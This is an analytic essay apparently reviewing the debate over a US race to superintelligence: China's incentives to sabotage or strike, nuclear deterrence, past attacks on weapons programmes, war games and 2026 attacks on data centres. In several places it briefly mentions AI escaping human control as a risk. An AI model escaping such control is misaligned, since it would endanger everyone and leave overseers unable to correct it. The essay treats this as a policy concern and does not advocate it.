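Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not be enough if China were sure that the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive advantage. They think China is likely to be much less certain, and that this uncertainty makes reassurance easier.

Promises of restraint need to be less convincing if China doubts that ASI would be decisive or that the United States would build it first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China considers American domination five times as bad as a preventive war and assumes that the war would stop the project. It attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 percent. If it is certain that ASI would be decisive and that the United States will build it first, American promises have to convince it that the chance of the United States abusing its advantage is no more than 20 percent. But if China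 puts the chance that ASI would be decisive at only 50 percent, and the chance that the United States would get there first at 60 percent, it has at most a 30 percent chance of facing such an advantage. It would then hold back even if it thought the United States was 65 percent likely to abuse it.

The promise might also need to last only a few years, if China expected to catch up in that time. Delaney gives another reason China might believe it. A state can be sure of winning a conflict and still lose a lot by fighting. If a few Chinese missiles might survive, or if trade with China were worth more than ruling it, the United States might prefer to leave China alone. Even so, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards.

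China would also become less uncertain as the American project approached success. If China came to put both chances in the example at 90 percent, American promises would have to bring the third below about 25 percent. The United States would therefore find it easiest to reassure China early on, when an attack was least likely anyway, and hardest near the end. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss reassurance, arguing that Russia, for instance, would take no comfort in American promises to use ASI peacefully. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build up trust deliberately.

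### What these proposals mean for a race

If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, no state can race openly to ASI for long, and the United States should not try. An advocate of racing could accept their account of the threat of sabotage and still argue for resisting it. Wildeford and Delaney describe an approach in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. The RAND proposals would let the United States keep developing AI and stay level with its rivals, but they provide no reason to put speed first.

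Reassurance is the most useful of these ideas to someone who wants to race. Katzke and Futerman allow three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Reassurance, if it succeeded, would add a fourth, in which China understands ASI, sees the United States approaching it and expects to lose the race, but still decides that an attack is not worth the risk. Delaney therefore recommends that anyone who prefers an American race over MAIM combine credible commitments not to crush China with hardened data centres and a threat of severe retaliation.

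Only some advocates of racing could support promising not to dominate China. A government that wants ASI to keep China from dominating it could make that promise without losing anything essential, but one that seeks the lasting military superiority Amodei wanted in 2024 would be giving up much of what it was racing for. China would also still have to fear an accident, because an American ASI that escaped control could destroy China whatever the United States intended.

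Time is another obstacle. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one class of hardware controls that could limit what AI systems can do may take several years to develop. Their stronger guarantees also depend on inspection and on reliable control of AI behaviour, neither of which developers have yet achieved. Unless a state gave up some of its speed to wait for these measures, it would have to rely on diplomacy, its reputation and whatever doubts China still had about ASI.

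## Whether superintelligence would be militarily decisive

Both advocates and critics of racing assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Katzke and Futerman make this assumption without defending it. They say only that, for it to hold, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability and defeat an enemy's nuclear retaliation. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that any state could defeat nuclear retaliation, even with far better AI than its rival.

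Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. They went through the technical details in a podcast interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The political scientist James Fearon reached a similar conclusion in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

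### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The most direct way to escape retaliation is to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Missile silos don't move, so the main difficulty is finding submarines and mobile launchers.

A navy looking for submarines has tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers have to rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might pick up surface wakes. Underwater drones could extend the search, but most have little endurance, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number. The defender could sabotage drones near its own coast and play recordings of submarines through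 underwater speakers.

The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy all of them along with the rest of the Soviet arsenal. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be enough to lose the war. If submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

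AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China shows its launchers in public parades, which gives developers pictures to train AI on. If AI narrowed down where the launchers might be, an attacker could cover the remaining area with nuclear warheads. But even without advanced AI, the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive its launchers faster and move them at night or under cloud.

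### Stopping the surviving warheads, or the order to fire them

An attacker that missed some of its rival's weapons might hope to shoot down the missiles fired in return. It would have less than half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy said in late 2025 that the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could speed up the tracking and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, and a rival that knew it was being watched could alter its missile tests to mislead the algorithms.

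A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that drug smugglers get huge volumes of goods past determined governments, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices by the same routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help, and the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. An intruder would probably need access for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack. Fearon would isolate the most important computers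 from outside networks and add printed tables of random codes to the encryption. No amount of computing power can break a random code that is used only once.

Cutting communications would also only delay retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have instructed them to retaliate if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leadership had been killed.

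### An attack that nobody can rehearse

All these steps would have to work together the first time. Fearon can't see how even a very advanced AI could estimate the chance of success, because the attack would depend on thousands of hardware, software and human components that nobody could test in realistic conditions.

Suppose an attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 warheads. If the warheads' fates were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 26 percent. If each survivor then had a 50 percent chance of failing or being shot down, the attacker's chance of losing a city would be about 14 percent. That may be too high for a government that, as Katzke and Futerman argue, will not risk a single major city. In practice the warheads' fates would not be independent, since one successful deception could save a whole class of weapons.

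The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable for any machine, however intelligent. Winter-Levy is not sure Geist is right. Lalwani questions whether a president would be sure enough that an AI had found every Chinese weapon to order an attack.

A government might value AI that made retaliation much weaker, even if it could not prevent retaliation entirely. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, such AI would be valuable because it would make American threats to escalate more believable. China could still deter an unprovoked attack, but it might have to give way in a crisis over something less vital than its survival.

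Much of the sceptics' case rests on how the weaker side would respond. A state worried about its deterrent might build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital. These steps would make a first strike less likely to succeed, but they would also increase the risk of an accident. ASI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it did not enable any state to win one.

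### Why a larger economy might not be enough

Some advocates expect ASI to bring dominance through enormous economic growth, whether or not it also provides a way to disarm China. Sceptics point to North Korea. Its population is about 7 percent of America's, and the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times its wealth, yet they have had little success in making its government give up anything it cares about. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the dispute.

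Military technology still matters in this world. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. But an advantage in a regional war would be a good reason to care who leads in AI.

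The growth might also come too slowly to be decisive. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that theories of military innovation pay too much attention to narrow inventions such as the aircraft carrier. General-purpose technologies such as electricity affect almost everything an army does, but their effects take a long time to arrive and depend on how far the technology has spread through the civilian economy. American power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories saw most of the productivity gain only in the 1920s, after reorganising around electric motors. If AI follows this pattern, the military advantage will go to the country that adopts it most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. Katzke and Futerman cite this work when they say that gradual progress would let rivals keep up.

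The comparison with electricity may underestimate how fast AI will spread, because ASI, unlike electricity, could design its own applications. But somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use their products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that robotics has advanced fairly slowly, which might limit how quickly even a very intelligent system could mass-produce drones.

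### The reply that nobody can predict what ASI could do

The sceptics mostly discuss improved versions of methods that already exist. An advocate can object that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, predicts that the American government will automate military research and get years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Pimpale (2026) claims in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike practical. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he suggests that AI-assisted research could produce systems to find submarines and mobile launchers, and more accurate missiles to hit them.

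Fearon calls the most extreme form of this argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. Its advocates answer each countermeasure by imagining a new power for the AI, such as brainwashing the operators of isolated computers or detecting all bombs smuggled past a missile shield. Fearon has no answer to an AI with unlimited powers, but he thinks it would be a poor reason to race, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. In his view, the rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

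The sceptics are less certain about an AI with great but limited powers, perhaps twenty years ahead of the enemy in military technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military power faster than rivals can adapt. If it does, a nuclear force could be vulnerable for a period before its owner can fix the weakness. A rival would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at interpreting data it already collected. The rapid acceleration of AI research in 2026 makes such a period easier to imagine than it was when Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon wrote.

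Speed creates problems for the attacker too. A president might learn to trust a system that had been right about hidden weapons for many years, but a sudden leap in capability would leave no time to develop that trust, and little time to build new weapons or train people to use them. A slower rise would give the leader more time to prepare, but it would also give the rival time to protect its arsenal. Katzke and Futerman's two conditions are therefore hard to meet together. Both could still be met, especially if an attack needed mostly software and existing missiles, but the combination looks much less likely than advocates usually suggest.

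### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing either way

In *Against racing to AGI*, published in July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask only whether racing serves a state's own interests. They first accept the advocates' main premises, including that AGI would give its owner the means to dominate the world, and then dispute that premise.

Even then, they argue, the winner would face several separate dangers. AI might escape control, its owners might misuse it, or a rival might start a preventive war. A series of disruptions might add up to social collapse, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. Alignment research directly addresses only the first danger. The others need laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time that a race would use up.

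A race would also make alignment research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a government is unwilling to stop when they find it. If racing doubled the pace of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaced it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner could dominate its rivals. The size of the lead may matter more than crossing the decisive threshold that advocates seem to imagine. If AI progress is divided into levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can prevent a large gap by stealing models, copying their answers or sabotaging the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite diminishing returns from computing power and data, although progress in 2026 has weakened that argument. AI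 that rapidly improved itself might open up a large gap, but it would also be more likely to escape control, which would leave the state unable to use its lead.

They summarise the argument with scores for how good each outcome is for a state:

| Stage of the argument | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Its rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
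| After counting the dangers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that AGI is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, but that order shows how much the conclusion depends on cooperation. After they count the dangers, a state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. After they doubt that AGI is decisive, racing is still never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better choice only in the last row, and only if the rival holds back too. That would still be true if they had kept the 4 for racing alone, because mutual restraint scores 5. So their conclusion holds whether or not AGI is decisive, as long as cooperation is possible and as valuable as they think.

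Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores may understate their case. They lower the value of winning because AGI may not be decisive, but they leave the value of losing at 0. If the winner might be unable to dominate anyone, losing should also be less bad. If the score for losing were above 1, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

### When governments believe in an advantage that may not exist

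If ASI would be militarily decisive and both governments know it, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies in full, because the United States has a reason to race and China has a reason to stop it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AGI did break deterrence, the danger would be grave whoever won.

If instead the sceptics are right but both governments believe otherwise, the United States would take all the risks of a race for a decisive advantage it could not gain, and China would have as much reason to attack as if that advantage were real. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close it is or what it will do. Russia's work on Poseidon is a milder example. American missile defences could not stop a large Russian attack, but Russia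 apparently feared what they might become enough to look for a way around them.

The two governments could also disagree. If only American leaders thought ASI would be decisive, Chinese leaders would have no reason to attack at first, but speeches about winning a decisive weapon might change their minds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise governments to be careful about how they describe the need to race. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz similarly treats technological progress and beliefs about it as separate influences on the risks countries take when they bring AI into their nuclear forces.

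Most governments will probably be unsure whether ASI would be decisive. An advocate of racing might say that even a 15 percent chance of Chinese domination is worth racing to prevent. China could reason the same way about American domination, but attacking is a more drastic step than racing. With the odds used earlier for a missile strike, China would attack only if it put the chance of American domination above about 24 percent. At 15 percent, a race might not provoke an attack. This is a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, but a narrow one, because anything that made ASI look more likely to be decisive would both strengthen the American case for racing and bring China closer to attacking.

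If neither government believes that ASI would be decisive, China has no reason to start a war over it. An advocate of racing who takes this view avoids the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, but loses the main reason to hurry. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 percent risk. If half of that 20 percent comes from Chinese dominance, and such dominance is impossible, the risk of holding back falls to 10 percent, the same as the risk of building.

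The advocate could still want the United States to have the best AI to strengthen its economy, its cyberdefences and its ability to help defend Taiwan. But no country secures these benefits permanently by getting there first. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, "there is no GDP race", and a country that falls behind may catch up later. Export controls, better security at AI companies and wider use of AI in industry would help to keep an ordinary lead, and none requires a government to put speed ahead of safety.

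## Whether a rival would really attack

No government has tried to build ASI as a national project, so nobody knows how a rival would respond. Katzke and Futerman predict that China would have reason to attack, but the evidence on this is only indirect. It comes from theories of preventive war, past attacks on weapons programmes, war games, and what governments now say and do about AI. Overall, this evidence makes a deliberate war over AI look less likely than they suggest, and sabotage fairly likely.

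### When a shift in power leads to an attack

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), have studied the question most directly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed rapid progress towards AGI and asked whether it could tempt governments into war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, so their conclusions are not limited to ASI.

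In their framework, a government considering an attack looks at the shift in power it expects, how well different kinds of attack would work, and what it would lose by carrying them out. It also considers whether it will face a war with the rival anyway, or extreme demands once the rival is stronger. A government has strong reason to fight if it expects to be permanently at the mercy of an enemy, but little if it expects to trail for a few years and then catch up.

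Burdette and Demelash find that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect these effects to come fast and to favour whoever gets there first for a long time. In their view, such leaders might attack, but only if they also thought force could stop the rival without starting a general war as ruinous as losing.

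They work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Delaney's figures imply about a 42 percent chance that China would seriously sabotage American AI. Both estimates could be right, because a state can sabotage a project without starting a war.

If war is unlikely, racing still seems less risky than holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. Adding a 5 percent chance of a ruinous war raises the total risk to about 15 percent, which is still below the 20 percent risk of holding back.

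But Katzke and Futerman are writing about the case where China believes ASI would be decisive, which is when Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Chinese leaders will come to believe this, and a 25 percent chance that they would then go to war over it. The overall chance of war is 5 percent. An advocate who says that China is racing because it already understands what ASI means has to use the 25 percent figure instead, which raises the total risk of building ASI to about a third.

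Burdette and Demelash's other main conclusion is that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They repeat this in the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This conclusion is harder to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's argument, because the most likely attacker would be the country that had just won the race. The winner would know from its own system what AGI could do, while a country that was behind would have to act on a forecast. The winner's new weapons might also make an attack easier.

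An American government might find the possibility of striking first less frightening than a Chinese surprise attack, since it could decide not to strike. But if China were a year behind, the American advantage would last about a year unless the United States stopped China from catching up. A government that raced for lasting dominance would therefore have to consider starting the war itself.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spent years telling governments how powerful AI may become. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) drew the uncomfortable conclusion from the RAND work that a government is more likely to attack if it believes this. Keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive alternative. Burdette and Demelash would instead make an attack less worthwhile by spreading computing power over many protected data centres with spare capacity, much as Mazarr proposes.

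Building AI looks harmless, which gives Rendall and colleagues another reason to doubt that a preventive war would happen. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over it. When the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Kennedy administration could show photographs of them to its allies and the United Nations. A government that bombed a data centre would have to persuade the world that the computers inside, perhaps ones that people also used for everyday questions, had been about to end its country's independence.

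Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a war, though. They think a government might risk one over AI, especially if its rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first, and in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power.

### What past attacks on weapons programmes show

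States have bombed nuclear weapons programmes several times, but always before the target had a nuclear weapon. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid in June 1981, and Iraq could do little in return. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped soon afterwards.

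These attacks were better at damaging facilities than at ending programmes. After Osirak, Saddam Hussein's government put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid made Iraq's leaders determined to pursue a programme they had been hesitant about. In Iran, inspectors lost track of much of the highly enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes, and the United States and Israel were bombing the country again by March 2026. An attacker that needed to delay an AI project for long would probably also have to strike again, at better-hidden targets.

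Sabotage has been less dangerous for the attacker. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, but it did not go to war. American prosecutors later accused hackers working for Iran of attacking dozens of American banks, and many analysts took those attacks to be retaliation.

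Nuclear weapons do not seem to protect a country from secret sabotage. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's weapons programme around 2010, when North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices. The attempt failed because the saboteurs could not reach the isolated computers that ran the programme. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had later ordered more cyberattacks on North Korea's missile tests. This shows that a government may be willing to risk secretly sabotaging a nuclear power even if it would not risk bombing one. It does not prove that China would dare to sabotage an American project, because North Korea was much weaker than the United States.

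The United States considered stopping China from building its first nuclear weapon. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

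The United States did not attack China's nuclear program in 1964 partly because a few Chinese bombs would not have overturned the balance of power. A State Department study earlier that year had concluded that the threat did not justify the military and political risks of an attack. American intelligence was also poor. In August, analysts thought the first test would probably come after the end of the year, and they expected a plutonium bomb, but China tested a uranium device before the year ended. They made these mistakes even though they had satellite photographs of the test site and the United States had understood the technology for twenty years. An intelligence agency trying to predict when an AI project would produce superintelligence would have far less information. Mazarr doubts that governments could ever know enough about a rival's AI to justify starting a war.

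By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and over the summer Soviet officials hinted that the Soviet Union might attack China's nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react. The Nixon administration made clear that it disapproved, and no attack came. Historians disagree about whether the Soviets were serious or only wanted to frighten China into border talks. China's leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing in October, as the talks were about to begin.

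The attack that the Soviet Union considered making on China is probably the closest historical match to the one Katzke and Futerman fear, and it counts against their argument. The Soviet Union held back even though it had thousands of warheads and China had perhaps a few dozen. In a race to superintelligence, China would be attacking a country with several times as many warheads as it has.

Two conflicts in 2025 support the view that a rival would attack. In May, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, hit each other's air bases with missiles and drones, and stopped after four days. In June, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed bombers that could carry them. Neither conflict led to a nuclear response. A Chinese leader might conclude that a nuclear power will tolerate serious conventional attacks on its own territory. But neither case involved a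 surprise attack in peacetime on a project that the victim thought vital to its future. India and Pakistan were fighting over a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and Ukraine had been at war with Russia for more than three years.

Even the cases of restraint may be a poor guide to ASI. The United States still had an overwhelming nuclear arsenal after it let China test a bomb in 1964. If China let the United States build ASI, and ASI worked as advocates of racing expect, Chinese missiles would no longer deter the United States. One of Burdette and Demelash's variables is the size of the expected shift in power, and no past weapons programme threatened a shift that large. China would therefore have more reason to attack than any government had in these cases. But another variable is the danger of attacking, and an attack on the United States would be far more dangerous than the raids on Iraq and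 Iran.

### What war games add

Since history offers no close parallel, researchers have asked people to act out a race. Katzke and Futerman cite *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and leading AI companies. Players choose which technologies to develop and how to treat their rivals, and facilitators decide the results.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races usually made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often negotiated agreements, but these were hard to sustain. Cybersecurity was very important throughout, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These findings fit the idea that a race is dangerous.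 They give much weaker support to the prediction that the losing side would attack, because they are general patterns that facilitators noticed, and instability could include anything from theft to war.

The games that Abecassis describes, in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other and carried on more slowly, are more relevant, though there were few of them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed AGI would give an advantage to the first country that had it wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by cutting short its usual procedures.

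"Aggressive" need not mean violent, so these players were not necessarily asking for an attack. Still, the result agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view that governments become more willing to take drastic steps when they believe in a first-mover advantage. It also suggests that they would act quickly. American officials argued about China's bomb for more than a year before deciding not to act against it, but a government that thought it had only weeks might skip that debate.

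A war game can show how a reasonable person might talk themselves into an attack, or reveal a possible misunderstanding that nobody had thought of, but it cannot establish how likely a real attack is. The organisers decide how fast AI improves, how well sabotage works and how much each team knows, and these choices may largely determine the result. Players in a game about transformative AI also know that it is coming, whereas Chinese leaders in a real race might refuse to believe it until it is too late. Americans and Europeans who work on AI policy may also be poor stand-ins for those leaders.

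Players in war games lose nothing by starting a war, but this does not always make them reckless. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that experienced players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a simulation. His finding makes it a little more believable that players who choose sabotage over open attack are behaving as real officials would.

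### Data centres as military targets

Until recently, an attack on a data centre was only a scenario in such games. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history.

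According to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain. Another attack damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

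As Brookings explains, an attacker can shut down a large computing cluster without destroying the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Owners can reinforce buildings, put equipment underground and install air defences, but these measures are expensive and may not withstand repeated waves of cheap drones. So the attacks support Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a limited conventional strike could stop a training run.

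Iran's attacks are much weaker evidence that China would attack data centres in the United States. Iran was already under attack, its targets were outside the United States, and it was not trying to slow the development of AI. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects the United States and China to keep most of their data centres at home, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks could reach them.

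Building data centres abroad would weaken deterrence, because an attacker could hit them without hitting American soil and might expect a milder response. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to put frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If the Gulf held a tenth of a project's computing power, destroying all of it would slow the project only a little. But Brookings expects the largest training clusters to be slow and expensive to replace, so the United States could lose its lead if it had moved them to the Gulf and they were destroyed.

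### An American proposal to prepare for strikes on China

The best-known recent discussion of attacking a rival's AI project is American, with China as the target. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* in 2026 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He thinks the United States is ahead but that China could make a surprise breakthrough and come close to AGI first, perhaps through its strength in robotics.

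Stokes wants the government to study in advance how it could intervene. The options include diplomacy, stealing the Chinese technology, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, possibly before it works. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and points out that conventional weapons can destroy a data centre. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and consider the risk of a general war. Stokes also wants them to work out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack.

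The think tank's proposal to prepare for a strike makes it harder to dismiss a preventive attack as something no serious official would consider, even though the think tank does not make American policy and preparing for a strike is very different from ordering one.

William Hartung, an American arms analyst, objected that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers over something China might never do with its data centres. Within days of the proposal, the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha reported it under the headline *“Reckless in the Extreme”* (2026) and complained that Stokes was using an imagined technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The complaint suggests that Guancha did not take AGI very seriously. But a Chinese general might respond to the same news by planning to protect China's data centres, or to hit American ones first in a crisis.

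### War by way of a crisis

A government could attack a rival's AI project without having planned a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make any serious crisis between the United States and China harder to manage. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide. A nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its weapons, although several governments have given assurances against this. Such a system might miss something a person would grasp at once, or an enemy might trick it.

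Secrecy would add to the danger. If China had secretly hacked American weapons, the United States might enter a confrontation believing it was stronger than it was. Officials would also have to judge the situation from huge amounts of AI-generated information, some of it perhaps forged by a third country that wanted to worsen the crisis.

A war that began over Taiwan could easily spread to AI projects. In peacetime, China would have to weigh the danger of American ASI against the danger of starting a war. Once it was fighting the United States, attacking a data centre would add much less risk. Under Burdette and Demelash's framework, an attack becomes more attractive when conflict seems unavoidable and striking would do the attacker little extra harm. Iran's attacks on Amazon fit this pattern, since they came only after a war had started for other reasons.

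A crisis over Taiwan is a more plausible route to an attack than a surprise strike in peacetime, and it could lead to one even if Chinese leaders were not certain that ASI would be decisive. But such a crisis might never happen. As an advocate of racing could point out, the United States should avoid a war over Taiwan whether or not it builds ASI. Still, a government racing for ASI would have more to lose from such a war, and China might have more reason to start one before the project succeeded.

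### What China's leaders seem to believe

Chinese leaders have little reason to risk war over ASI unless they think an American system would be a serious threat. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy, found little public evidence that the Chinese state sees a breakthrough to AGI as a medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. Few Chinese organisations are openly racing to build AGI, though DeepSeek is an important exception. CNAS does not treat AGI as the central goal of Chinese policy.

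China's public silence about AGI is weak evidence that it isn't interested, however. According to War on the Rocks, the Communist Party worries that AGI could create new centres of power and destabilise politics, so Chinese technologists have good reason not to promote it, even if they privately expect it soon. The China specialist Julian Gewirtz has pointed out that the government might be secretly committed to building it first.

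Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. In the nuclear arms race, both sides kept their work secret and controlled the technology tightly, and AI development does not yet look like that. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Some of these people believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had inside knowledge, an interest in competition, and a habit of overstating foreign threats.

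They point out that the United States has not always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach ASI would rule the world would be very unlikely to let its rival buy such chips. Washington has since tightened some restrictions, however.

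If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, a Chinese attack is unlikely for now, and the advocates' main reason for racing is weak too. But China's present calm is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States openly started a crash programme for ASI. If the move from AGI to ASI took months or years, Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond. Only an unexpected jump, perhaps from a new algorithm, would be likely to catch it unprepared.

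Chinese officials may also be starting to take the idea more seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

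The warning concerns AI that escapes human control, which would endanger everyone. One essay does not show that China's leaders fear an American weapon, and a government worried about losing control of AI might well prefer to negotiate limits on both countries. But an intelligence explosion is also the most likely way for one country to get far ahead of the rest. An official who thinks it could threaten human survival could easily wonder what would happen to China's nuclear deterrent if it took place in an American laboratory.

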